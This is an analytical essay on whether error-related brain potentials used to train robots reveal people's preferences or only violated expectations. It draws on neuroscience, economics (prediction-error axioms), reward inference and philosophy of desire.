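# Do involuntary brain responses reveal preferences or only violated expectations?

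## Brain responses to errors and why their meaning is disputed

An error-related potential, or ErrP, is a brief electrical brain response that follows an error a person makes or observes. Psychologists described it in the early 1990s in people who pressed the wrong key in fast reaction tasks. Later experiments found similar responses in people who watched another person or a machine make an error. Engineers now use the response to correct and train robots. A computer detects it and treats it as negative feedback on what the robot has just done. Researchers disagree about what the response reflects, and therefore about what a machine trained on it learns.

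Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues built a system of this kind, described in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021). A robot arm moves from one side of a table to the other with a wine glass in its way. Some of its paths give the glass plenty of room, and others pass so close that a collision looks likely. A volunteer watches, wearing a cap of electrodes. If the volunteer's brain produces an ErrP during a close pass and a program detects it, the system gives that path less weight when it works out which movements to reward. The aim was to let each user teach the arm how cautiously to move.

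The volunteer's reaction might have meant "I dislike that", "that was a mistake", or only "I did not expect that". Batzianoulis and colleagues describe ErrPs as responses to actions that do not match the user's expectations, and they use them to infer the user's preferences. This inference looks more direct than it is because "expect" can mean either "demand" or "predict". A teacher with a lazy class may demand homework on Monday while predicting that the students won't hand it in.

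### The response in the recording

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single event is small and mixed with signals from other brain activity, eye movements and muscles. Researchers therefore align many recordings to the moment of the event and average them, which tends to cancel out unrelated activity. For the ErrP, they usually average the error trials and the correct trials separately, then subtract the correct average from the error average.

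*Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) reports that the average EEG signal after an error dips at about 200 milliseconds and peaks near 300, at an electrode a little in front of the crown of the head. Psychologists had already named and studied similar deflections. The feedback-related negativity (FRN) is a dip about 250 milliseconds after people learn how they have done, and it is usually larger for bad news than for good. It was first reported in people who tried to mark off one second with a button press and then learned whether they had succeeded. The P300 is a rise that starts about 300 milliseconds after an event and is larger when the event is rare or matters to the task. Researchers usually produce it with the oddball task, in which a different stimulus occasionally interrupts a run of identical ones. An odd tone can therefore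 produce a P300 even if nobody has made a mistake or dislikes the tone. Errors also strengthen the theta rhythm, an oscillation of 4 to 8 cycles per second, over the front and middle of the scalp.

Engineers call any detectable response in this family an ErrP. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* distinguishes seven types by the situation that produces them. The reviewers hoped to find a characteristic set of peaks for each type but could not. For example, people watching a cursor make an error showed a rise, a dip and another rise within a third of a second, while people watching a robot make an error showed a rise at 300 milliseconds and a dip at 400. The reviewers suggest that engineers accept this because the exact meaning of each peak is irrelevant to their applications. That is reasonable when the goal is to detect a mistake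 and undo it, but harder to defend when the response sets a reward, because the machine will then learn to avoid whatever the response tracks.

### What "involuntary" means here

The observer does not choose to produce an ErrP and cannot easily withhold it. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, write that it occurs "unwittingly". People may still have some influence over it. Shane and Weywadt (2014), in *Voluntary Modulation of Anterior Cingulate Response to Negative Feedback*, scanned volunteers' brains during the one-second timing task and asked them on some runs to increase or decrease their brain's response to bad feedback, without telling them how. Activity in the medial frontal cortex, which most researchers take to be the source of the FRN, rose when volunteers tried to raise it but showed only a downward trend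 when they tried to lower it. The study analyzed blood flow in 17 people, so it is weak evidence about the ErrP itself, but it suggests that the response is easier to exaggerate than to suppress.

The ErrP is involuntary, but its size varies with whether people notice the error and with their mental state. In *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026) had people steer a cursor that sometimes veered off by a few degrees. The late positive part of the ErrP averaged about 1.5 microvolts when they noticed a six-degree deviation and 0.4 when they missed it. Among the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review, one found a weaker response when participants had a heavy workload of mental arithmetic, and another found a weaker response when participants were bored. A missing ErrP may therefore mean that the person approved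 of what the robot did, or that they were occupied with another task.

### The engineers' case for the signal

Engineers are interested in the ErrP because reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn reward, requires somebody to specify the reward. Writing the reward by hand takes expert knowledge, and a slightly different task may need a new one. A person can supply it through feedback instead, but *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) points out that giving feedback continuously is demanding and tiring. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) adds that button presses and side-by-side comparisons interrupt the interaction they are supposed to improve. The ErrP requires no button press and comes within about half a second of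 the event, so a computer can tie it to a particular action while the person carries on with the task.

Some users have little alternative to brain signals because, as Batzianoulis and colleagues point out, people with severe motor disabilities can hardly signal a complaint explicitly. The researchers' set-up suits people who keep some movement but lack fine control, and they suggest that an eye-tracker could replace its hand-operated control for people who are paralysed. Some judgments are also hard for anyone to put into words. A robot's movements can seem wrong to an observer before the observer can say why, and Kim and colleagues argued in 2017 that brain activity is a good source for such evaluations.

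Gherman and Zander (2025) apply the same reasoning to chatbots in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*. They note that human raters usually judge a whole answer after it is finished and give no reasons, whereas brain responses could be recorded as a person reads. In their study of 13 readers, a program distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy. It could not tell whether the reader agreed or disagreed, so a developer could learn from it which words mattered to readers but not which side they took.

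The brain responds quickly, but a computer needs a stretch of EEG before it can classify the response. In the wine-glass experiment, volunteers also held a joystick, which they released when a path looked wrong. The program detected the ErrP an average of 0.76 seconds after the release, partly because it was trained on the half-second of EEG following each release. For people who can move a hand, releasing the joystick was therefore faster, though the brain response still has the advantage of taking no effort.

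### From brain response to reward

The 2025 system of Kim and colleagues shows the conversion in its plainest form.

1. Record the EEG of people watching a robot that sometimes errs. The recordings came from an earlier experiment with twelve participants and a real robot. The program cuts them into two-second windows, each aligned to the moment when the robot's action became apparent.
2. Label each window. The label e is 1 if the robot erred on that trial and 0 if it did not.
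3. Train a decoder, a classifier that takes in a window of EEG and puts out p, its estimate of the probability that the person has just perceived an error. Training adjusts the decoder to make the average of −[e ln p + (1 − e) ln(1 − p)] as small as possible. This penalty is close to zero when p is close to the label and grows steeply when the decoder is confident and wrong.
4. Compute the reward, r = 1 − p. An action followed by p = 0.9 earns 0.1, and an action followed by p = 0.2 earns 0.8. The system then combines this figure with ordinary task rewards, such as credit for placing the object and penalties for collisions.

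Other systems vary the last step. In their 2017 experiment, Kim and colleagues gave the robot a 0 when the decoder detected an ErrP and a 1 when it did not. Batzianoulis and colleagues used 1 − p to weight each whole path. Another program then inferred from the weighted paths which region around the glass the user preferred.

A decoder can penalise a correct action through a false alarm or reward a wrong one by missing an ErrP, as *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* explains. In the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues collected, average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87%. Better electrodes and classifiers may reduce these mistakes, but they would not change the label in step 2.

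The experimenter assigns that label according to whether the robot departed from what the experimenter had defined as correct, without having to ask the observers whether they minded. So p estimates the probability that the experimenter labeled the trial an error, given the observer's EEG. A perfect decoder would reproduce the experimenter's list of robot errors, and it could use any EEG feature that helps it do so, whatever produces that feature. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) acknowledges that brain activity from button presses may have contributed to the difference between error and correct trials, because participants pressed a button only on error trials.

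According to *Should robots display what they hear?*, researchers across human-robot interaction also overwhelmingly decide for themselves what counts as a robot's error, although participants may consider a technical fault appropriate behaviour.

The wine-glass recordings are an exception. Iwane, Billard and Millán (2023), in *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance*, reanalysed them and counted a trial as an error if the observer had released the joystick, so the label reflects the observer's own judgement. But observers were told to release the joystick whenever the path was undesirable, which the instructions explained as a risk of hitting the glass. A release could therefore mean that the observer disliked the path or that they expected an accident, and the label does not distinguish between the two.

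### Five things the response might track

Definitions in the engineering literature tend to leave open what ErrPs reflect. *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* describes them as arising when a user perceives an "incorrect or unexpected" action, and much of the dispute is about which of the two the signal reflects. *EgoOddball* (2026), a paper on automatic failure detection in robots, is more careful and treats rarity, violated expectation and task error as distinct targets. A signal that is supposed to reveal preferences has five possible interpretations that need to be distinguished.

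- Rarity is how seldom events of a given kind occur. If the arm passes close to the glass on one trip in twenty, a close pass is rare no matter who is watching.
- Unexpectedness depends on the observer. Its measure is surprise, S = −ln p, where p now stands for the probability the observer gave the event beforehand. A warning light before every close pass would leave close passes as rare as ever and make them hardly surprising. Familiar things can surprise too: *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* gives the example of opening the fridge and finding a shirt one knows well.
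- A goal error is an action that misses the goal the actor had or was evidently pursuing. An arm that goes for the red cup and brings the blue one has made a goal error, even if the person was privately hoping for the blue one.
- An outcome is bad for the observer when it has low value for that person. A close pass may alarm the owner of the glass and leave a visitor indifferent, though both saw the same path and the arm reached its target.
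- An endorsed evaluation is the judgment a person stands by after reflection, knowing the relevant facts. The alarmed owner might learn that the arm holds its course to within a millimetre and that the wider path would take it over an open laptop, and decide that the close pass was the better choice.

An ordinary ErrP experiment cannot show whether the brain responds to an error as unexpected, wrong or unwelcome, because the experimenter makes errors rare and asks participants to care about correct performance. In 2017, Kim and colleagues trained their decoder on sessions in which the robot erred on 11% of trials. For an observer who has learned that frequency, an error has a surprise of −ln 0.11, or about 2.2, and a correct action has a surprise of −ln 0.89, or about 0.12, so errors are about 19 times as surprising as correct actions. Most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review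 programmed the robot to err on 20 to 35% of trials, and even at 35% an error is more than twice as surprising as a correct action.

*On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2022) reviews rival explanations of the closely related dip that follows a person's own mistaken key press. According to one influential account, the brain produces the dip when the consequences of an action are worse than expected. According to another, the brain produces it when an expected event fails to occur, whether that is good or bad. Both accounts fit much of the same data because errors are rare in most experiments, so a bad outcome is usually also an unexpected one.

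*Learning From the Slips of Others* found that people observing algorithms had a larger late brain response to errors by reliable algorithms than to errors by unreliable ones. Surprise would explain this, because reliable algorithms seldom fail. But people may also mind more when a machine they trusted fails.

For some tasks, this ambiguity matters little. In the final test of the 2017 experiment, participants decided which gesture should send the robot left, right or forward. A wrong move broke the person's own rule, so a response to the goal error could reasonably be treated as a response to something unwanted. In the wine glass example there is no such rule. Observers differ on how near is too near, and a robot trained only on which paths startle people would still lack information about which paths they would choose.

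## What a response must show to count as evidence of a preference

A brain response is evidence that a person disliked a robot's action only if the response would probably have been weaker had they liked it. If the action was so unusual that the response would have been just as strong either way, the engineer learns nothing from it about what the person wants. A simple model illustrates how this can happen, though the real response is certainly more complicated.

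R = a·S + b·max(0, V − v) + noise

R is the size of the response to one event, and S is surprise, −ln p, as defined earlier. V is the value the observer expected on average, and v is the value of what happened. Disappointment is max(0, V − v), which is how much worse the outcome was than expected, or zero if it was no worse. The weights a and b set how strongly the response depends on surprise and disappointment, respectively.

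Suppose both weights are 1 and the observer is watching the robot arm carry things past the wine glass. The arm takes a detour to which the observer had given a probability of 0.135, so surprise is 2.0. The detour is as good as the usual path, so there is no disappointment and R is about 2. Now suppose the arm usually hits the glass, and the observer had given a collision a probability of 0.9. When the arm hits the glass, surprise is only 0.1, but if disappointment is 1.9, R is again about 2. An engineer who sees only R cannot tell the harmless detour from the collision, and a robot trained on R would learn to avoid both equally.

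In this model, a familiar bad event produces a strong response only if it is extremely bad, because an observer who expects it has already allowed for most of the loss. Suppose the only possible outcomes are a collision, with probability p, and a clean pass, which is better by an amount D. V is then the probability-weighted average of the two, and the disappointment at a collision is (1 − p)·D. With p at 0.9, a disappointment of 1.9 requires a D of 19. An engineer who reads a weak response as approval will therefore make mistakes.

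Under the same formula, changing the frequency of errors does little to show what the response tracks. As p rises, both −ln p and (1 − p)·D fall, so a response that shrinks when errors become common could reflect surprise, disappointment or a mixture. Subtracting the average response to correct actions from the average response to errors doesn't help either. At the 11% error rate of Kim and colleagues' 2017 experiment, the subtraction would leave 2.1a + 0.89bD. Even if b were zero and the observer did not care about the errors at all, a decoder could still learn from the remaining difference of 2.1a.

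An EEG recording contains many measurements, and surprise and disappointment might show up at different electrodes or at different times. But to tell them apart, researchers first have to establish which part of the recording corresponds to surprise and which to disappointment.

### Why a signed error does not rank outcomes

Even if engineers could isolate the signed reward prediction error (v − V, the value received minus the value expected) from surprise, they could not read preferences directly from it. Someone who expects 10 and gets 8 has an error of −2. If the same person expects 2 on another day and gets 5, the error is +3. Ranking the outcomes by this signal puts 5 above 8, although the person would rather have 8.

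If the engineer knows the expectations, they can recover the right order by adding them back to the signals, which gives −2 + 10 = 8 and 3 + 2 = 5. The experimenter can also make the expectations equal. If the person faces an even chance of 8 or 5, they expect 6.5 either way, and the signals are +1.5 and −1.5, which is the correct order. A third option is to measure expectations independently, for example by asking people what they think will happen.

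Neuroscientists who study prediction errors usually start with what a person values and use it to interpret the error, whereas the engineers start with the error signal. Diederen and Fletcher (2020) note in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* that researchers need to know how much a person values a reward before they can work out the sign and size of the error. Someone who expects £10 and receives £16 has an error of £6 if they care about pounds. To find out what people care about, researchers have them choose repeatedly between options, give ratings or bid in auctions. An engineer who tries to infer value from the error signal does so without the measurement normally used to interpret it.

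People's deliberate feedback, like their brain signals, depends on what they have come to expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. In the third round every dog took the same roundabout route, which avoided the green tiles but wasted time, and the workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. Their ratings depended on what the dog had done before. The average was +9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through the green, −18.3 if it had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

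MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as an "advantage". *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the same formula, A = Q − V, where Q is the value of an action in a given situation and V is the average value of what the agent currently tends to do there. The advantage correctly ranks the actions available in one situation, since V is the same for all of them. It can't be used to compare actions in different situations, or feedback from before and after the agent improved.

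A learner can sometimes treat a score measured against a baseline as if it were reward and still do well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) tries to explain why this works when the baseline is the best the agent could have done. The best action then scores zero and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximizes the score will still choose the best actions. The baseline for a brain response is less convenient because it is whatever the observer expected. The user of a bad robot may expect an outcome worth 2 and be pleasantly surprised by one worth 5, even though one worth 8 was available.

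### Conditions for a signed error and for surprise

The argument so far has assumed that somebody has found a signal that encodes v − V. Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, worked out how to check. They are economists, and they were writing about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but their conditions apply to any signal that might be a signed reward prediction error. Imagine recording the response to every prize from every lottery that could yield it. The recordings must then satisfy three axioms:

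- If one prize produces a larger response than another when both could come from the same lottery, it must do so for every lottery that contains both.
- If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same must hold for any other prize that both lotteries contain.
- All prizes that the person was certain to receive must produce the same response.

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) states that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary when there are only two prizes. With more prizes, the proof needs further technical assumptions about continuity.

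A signal that passes can be used to rank prizes, but only within one lottery. It gives no information about prizes the person was sure of getting, because a guaranteed 8 and a guaranteed 5 produce the same response. An observer who can predict a robot perfectly will therefore produce no useful signal about it, however strongly they feel.

The signal also gives only the order of outcomes. Caplin and Dean show that any rescaling that keeps this order fits the data equally well, so we can't tell from the signal whether a collision is twice as bad as a near miss or a hundred times as bad. This is a problem for engineers who add a brain-based reward to ordinary rewards for finishing the task, because the robot's behaviour then depends on the relative sizes of the rewards. A version of the theory with stronger assumptions does allow comparisons of amounts.

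Even then, connecting the signal with choice requires a separate assumption. Caplin and Dean explicitly add the assumption that the person picks the lottery with the highest reward according to the signal. They also point out that dopamine may be only one component in a richer process of learning and choosing. Caplin reported that activity in a reward-related area of the brain satisfied the axioms, but left open whether the recovered numbers were "beliefs" and "rewards" in the ordinary sense.

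A response must meet different conditions to count as evidence of surprise. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (Liu, Linnell and Bach, 2026) sets these out for electric shocks. If a response tracks surprise, it should be equally large whether or not a shock with a 50% chance occurs. It should be larger for a shock that had a 20% chance than for one that had an 80% chance, and the opposite should hold when no shock occurs. The study measured skin conductance, pupil size, heart rhythm and breathing. All four responded strongly to the shock, but none fitted the pattern expected for surprise or for signed prediction error, which also reflects whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. So a bodily response can reliably mark an unpleasant event without encoding either kind of prediction error.

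The two-term model also leaves out importance. Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement*, criticize much of the literature for confusing importance with surprise. At the same odds, losing 20 points is no more surprising than losing 5, but it matters more. A response that grows with the distance between v and V in either direction would be large for both big wins and big losses, so it would look like a response to bad news in an experiment that examined only losses. Rawls and colleagues therefore included trials on which people could win points, could only avoid losing them, or had nothing at stake. A response that depends on value should disappear when nothing is at stake, while a response to surprise should remain.

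### Feedback as a choice between options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a general method for turning human behaviour into evidence about reward. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice. An engineer specifies the options the person had and a "grounding", which maps each option to something the robot might do. The probability that the person chooses option c is then proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that c maps to. The parameter β measures how reliably people pick the better option, from choosing at random when β is zero to almost always choosing the best when β is large.

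A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead. Switching it off means the robot stops where it is, and doing nothing means it carries on. The robot can infer that the person probably preferred it to stop, and it shifts its beliefs towards reward functions that would make switching it off likely.

Jeon and colleagues build expectations into their model of praise and punishment. Praise counts as choosing what the robot did, and punishment counts as choosing what the person expected it to do. When β is 1, a person who expects 10 and gets 8 will punish with probability 0.88, and one who expects 2 and gets 5 will praise with probability 0.95. The robot infers that 8 is worse than 10 and that 5 is better than 2, but it infers nothing about how 8 compares with 5, so the reversal described earlier does not arise. However, the inference requires knowing what the person expected.

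An ErrP does not fit this framework as it stands, because the observer cannot withhold it. Switching off a robot is informative because the person could have left it on. The action doesn't have to be meant to inform the robot. Jeon and colleagues count shoes lined up by a front door as evidence about what the residents want, because somebody chose to line them up, even if not for a robot's benefit. The joystick in the wine-glass experiment fits much better than an ErrP, since volunteers could release it or keep hold.

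An engineer could treat the ErrP as if the person had chosen to punish the robot. Suppose ten people with the same preferences each see the harmless detour once, and each produces an ErrP out of surprise. The robot is comparing the hypothesis that the detour is as good as the usual path with the hypothesis that it is worse by 2. With β at 1, the choice rule gives punishment a probability of 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.88 under the second. Each ErrP therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 1.76, and ten multiply them by almost 300. The robot now gives a probability close to 1 to the false hypothesis that the detour is worse, and collecting more data would push that probability even higher.

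The remedy is to replace the choice rule with a model of how the response arises, such as the equation at the start of this section, with a and b estimated from events whose probability and value the experimenter knows. The robot could then update its beliefs as before. Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism will not suit every type of feedback, and warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

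Learning from ordinary feedback also requires a model, because any algorithm that infers a hidden reward from stated preferences has to assume something about how people produce those preferences (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). But the assumption that people tend to choose what they like is more obviously justified than the assumption that they have ErrPs only in response to things they dislike.

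### Goals and the mechanism that expresses them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that when the response is behaviour, a computer cannot learn the model of the response and the person's preferences together, however much data it has. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They then suppose that an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and ask which combinations of reward function and planner would produce that behaviour.

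Any reward function can explain a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions. Suppose a volunteer releases the joystick at every close pass to a glass. Perhaps they want the glass to survive and are acting sensibly. They might instead want it to break but be so confused that they always do the opposite of what would help. Or they might want nothing and release joysticks out of fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so we cannot tell which is true by observing more of it.

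The ambiguity could hurt anyone who relies on a robot for help. Whatever the robot does, at least one reward function fits everything it has observed but ranks its behavior poorly. Under that function, the robot falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that choosing the simplest explanation fails as well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning the sensible volunteer into the confused one takes little more than two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in front of the planner, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. The description of the volunteer with no wants is among the simplest of all, because the program need only contain the behaviour itself.

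A realistic description is probably longer, since it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine by less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it, and their formal results assume a reasonable programming language. The reversed description is a problem even if the realistic one is not longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites their work for the claim that robustly identifying rewards from demonstrations is generally impossible.

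People nevertheless judge each other's goals constantly and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but inferring preferences may be quite feasible with them.

An ErrP is not an action, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but the argument needs only a record of outputs and a hidden mechanism that produces them from the person's values. If the mechanism behind the ErrP takes the place of the planner, then for any values, some mechanism would have produced the recorded responses. The reversal also works here. If we give the observer the opposite values, replacing v with −v and V with −V, and replace the disappointment term with a delight term, max(0, v − V), the predicted responses stay the same.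 So the recordings cannot distinguish a person whose brain responds to disappointment from a person with opposite tastes whose brain responds to delight.

Brain recordings have one advantage over behaviour, which is that they give some access to the mechanism itself. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a hand that loses to Bob's only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps because she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could look inside and see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it.

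To infer a game-playing program's preferences from its variables, a programmer would have to be sure that the one labelled "chance of winning" really measures that. Neurons have no labels, and there may be no part of the brain that corresponds neatly to a preference. The word "error" in "error-related potential" comes from the experimenters' design. Treating the response as negative feedback is therefore a normative assumption for which researchers need some grounds.

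Three assumptions would let the engineer distinguish the detour from the collision. The first is that certain events are good or bad for this person. In the gambling experiment reported in *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012) explicitly assumed that participants preferred winning money to losing it and judged each result against keeping the money they had started with. The second assumption is that a and b are the same for new events as for these known ones. The third is that the experimenter knows what the person expected. The engineer can then subtract the surprise term, which leaves 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 for the detour and 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 for the collision.

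Under these assumptions, researchers can use a brain signal to extend what they already know about a person's preferences to new cases, but not to establish those preferences without prior knowledge. The first assumption needs support from outside the recording, and the most obvious source is people's choices. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, for example, describes a planned comparison of choices and brain activity. The original objection applies to choices too, but the assumption that people usually choose what they value is much easier to defend than any assumption about what a voltage means.

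### Tests that would separate the explanations

An experiment meant to show that a response reflects value should include events for which the rival explanations make different predictions. The table compares responses to surprise, to disappointment and to badness itself. A response to badness itself would depend on v regardless of what the person expected.

| Event | Surprise | Disappointment | Badness itself |
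|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected but good | Large | None | None |
| Certain but bad | None | None | Large |
| Same outcome at the same odds, but with a better alternative | No change | Larger | No change |

Unexpected good events are the easiest to arrange, but ordinary ErrP experiments leave them out. These events should range from trivial to important. If the response appears only for the important ones, it probably reflects importance rather than surprise. Some should be mistakes that happen to suit the observer, such as when the robot brings the blue cup by mistake to someone who was hoping for it. If these mistakes produce a larger response than equally unexpected good events that don't conflict with the robot's goal, the response may be tracking that goal rather than the observer's interests.

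Expected bad events test whether a response depends on value directly or only through a prediction error. If people still respond to a loss they were certain of, neither surprise nor disappointment can explain the response. If they don't respond, they may still have minded the loss, because a response that tracks only signed prediction error (how much better or worse an outcome is than expected) would also be absent.

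The most informative test presents the same event under different expectations, but how the experimenter changes those expectations matters. The simplest way is to change the odds of the event. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* reports that one brain region responded more strongly to a liquid when its delivery had been uncertain than when it had been guaranteed, whether the liquid was pleasant or unpleasant. If the experiment had used only the unpleasant liquid, researchers could have mistaken the response for disappointment, because surprise and disappointment both decrease as a bad event becomes more likely.

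Talmi and colleagues varied the stated probability of winning or losing £1 from 25% to certainty. For a signed error, the responses to wins and losses should slope in opposite directions as each outcome becomes more likely, and meet when it is certain. A magnetic signal from the brain at about 320 milliseconds met these requirements, but the win and loss responses that make up the FRN did not. Talmi and colleagues explain that researchers must examine the two responses separately because the difference between them can vary with probability even if only one of them does. Subtraction can therefore hide one response's failure to vary as required.

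Experimenters can also keep the odds the same and change the alternative. Suppose a person wins £5 on a coin toss, where the other side of the coin pays nothing in one game and £10 in another. The £5 has a surprise of 0.69 in both games. But the expected payout is £2.50 in the first game and £7.50 in the second, so the £5 is £2.50 better than expected in the first and £2.50 worse in the second. With the robot arm, the observer could see one of two signals before each trip. Both mean that a close pass has an even chance, but after one signal the alternative is a wide, safe path, and after the other it is a collision. The close pass is equally surprising in both cases, but only an observer who cares about the glass has a reason to be disappointed by it in the first case and relieved in the second.

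## Theories that define wanting by prediction error

Two theories of the mind link wanting and predicting, which engineers and their critics both tend to treat as separate. According to the reward theory of desire, a desire is a feature of the brain system that learns from reward prediction errors. In active inference, a preference is itself a kind of prediction. If either theory is right, an error signal could be more closely related to what a person wants than it seems.

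### Desire as a state of the reward system

Philosophers have often defined wanting something as being disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample is a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want the radios on.

Timothy Schroeder proposed an alternative in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by Arpaly and Schroeder, built a moral psychology on it. On their view, desiring something for its own sake consists in the brain's reward-learning system treating it as a reward. Aversions work the same way through a parallel system for punishment. Desires commonly cause feelings, changes in attention and impulses to act, but a desire can exist without any of these effects.

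"Reward" here means whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) describes how this learning works. The brain stores a value for each type of thing it has encountered and uses these values to compute how much reward to expect in the next moment. It separately computes how much reward is arriving now. When more arrives than expected, the positive reward prediction error raises the stored value and makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely. A negative error does the opposite. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, a novice dancer who takes a matching step back as his partner approaches and sees his partner smile. If the smile sets off a positive learning signal, then Juan wanted the smile, or wanted something it signified, such as approval.

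If this theory is right, a signed reward prediction error is a manifestation of desire, because the person's desires determine how much reward an event brings. A surprise signal would not be a manifestation of desire, since it would be the same whether the person wanted the event or dreaded it. The theory would therefore give engineers a good reason to look for a signed reward signal in the EEG, but it would not show that an ErrP is such a signal.

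Even a signed signal is only a manifestation of the desire. People keep their desires while they are asleep and no signal occurs. Schroeder therefore identifies a desire with the reward system being organized so that thoughts or perceptions of the desired thing would contribute to a reward signal if they occurred. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which is there whether or not it is switched on.

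A desire can also be fulfilled without producing a brain signal. Pober describes a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, the monkeys' dopamine system responded when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, it responded to the light instead of the juice, though the monkeys presumably wanted the juice as much as ever. Similarly, someone who has watched a robot for a long time might respond to the arm tilt that usually precedes a collision, and hardly at all to the collision. A program that looked for a response only after the collision would miss the earlier one.

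### Objections to the reward theory

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder picked the wrong state. A desire has to move people to act before they get what they want, but the brain can register a reward only after receiving it. Pober therefore identifies desire with expected reward. In one example, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child, buys one as an adult with his mouth watering, and finds it much too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Homer didn't want the bar, since it turned out not to be a reward. They could say that he wanted a certain taste and falsely believed the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and was disappointed.

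The two versions give almost opposite readings of the same brain signal, v − V, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Arpaly and Schroeder tie the strength of a desire to v, while Pober ties it to V. Suppose a robot brings someone a drink and the first sip produces a large negative signal in their brain. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory suggests that the person never wanted that drink very much, while Pober's suggests that the person wanted it a good deal and will want it less next time.

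The same difference affects how the theories treat addiction. Pober reads neuroscientific evidence as showing that drugs make the brain overestimate how rewarding the next dose will be. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, this overestimate adds motivation beyond what the addict's desires provide, so the addict is less to blame. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is the desire, so it doesn't excuse the addict in this way.

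Other objections concern desires that seem to have no role in learning. A woman may want her great-grandchildren to be happy, although she will die before she could learn anything from their happiness. The theory can probably handle this case, because it requires only that the thought of their happiness would contribute to a reward signal. The desire to do one's duty is a similar case, and Pober notes that the theory implies only that people feel slightly better when they see signs that they are doing their duty.

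An imaginary creature that makes plans and pursues goals but has no reinforcement learning is a harder case. The theory implies that this creature wants nothing. A defender could reply that desire is a natural kind, like water. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, so a liquid that merely looked and tasted the same would not be water. Likewise, if the reward system underlies desire in humans, something that produces similar behaviour in another way might not be desire.

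Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Three Faces of Desire* questions Schroeder's argument for this conclusion. Schroeder reasons that to be rewarded is to be given something one desires, so a scientific theory of reward should reveal what desire is. The reviewer replies that this uses "reward" in two senses. Ordinary rewards are things people deserve or consciously work for, while reinforcement can change behaviour without desert or conscious effort. This is a good objection to an argument from the meaning of the word, but Arpaly and Schroeder also argue from neuroscience that the reward system causes the things we normally attribute to desire.

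The more serious difficulty for anyone training a robot is that people desire things they do not value. The reward system of someone who has given up smoking may still treat nicotine as a reward. According to the theory, this person desires a cigarette, even if they think smoking is bad for them and wish they didn't want one. The learning signal does not distinguish desires people are glad to have from desires they would rather lose. Even a perfect measurement of desire would therefore not settle what the robot should do, though this is no objection to the theory as an account of desire.

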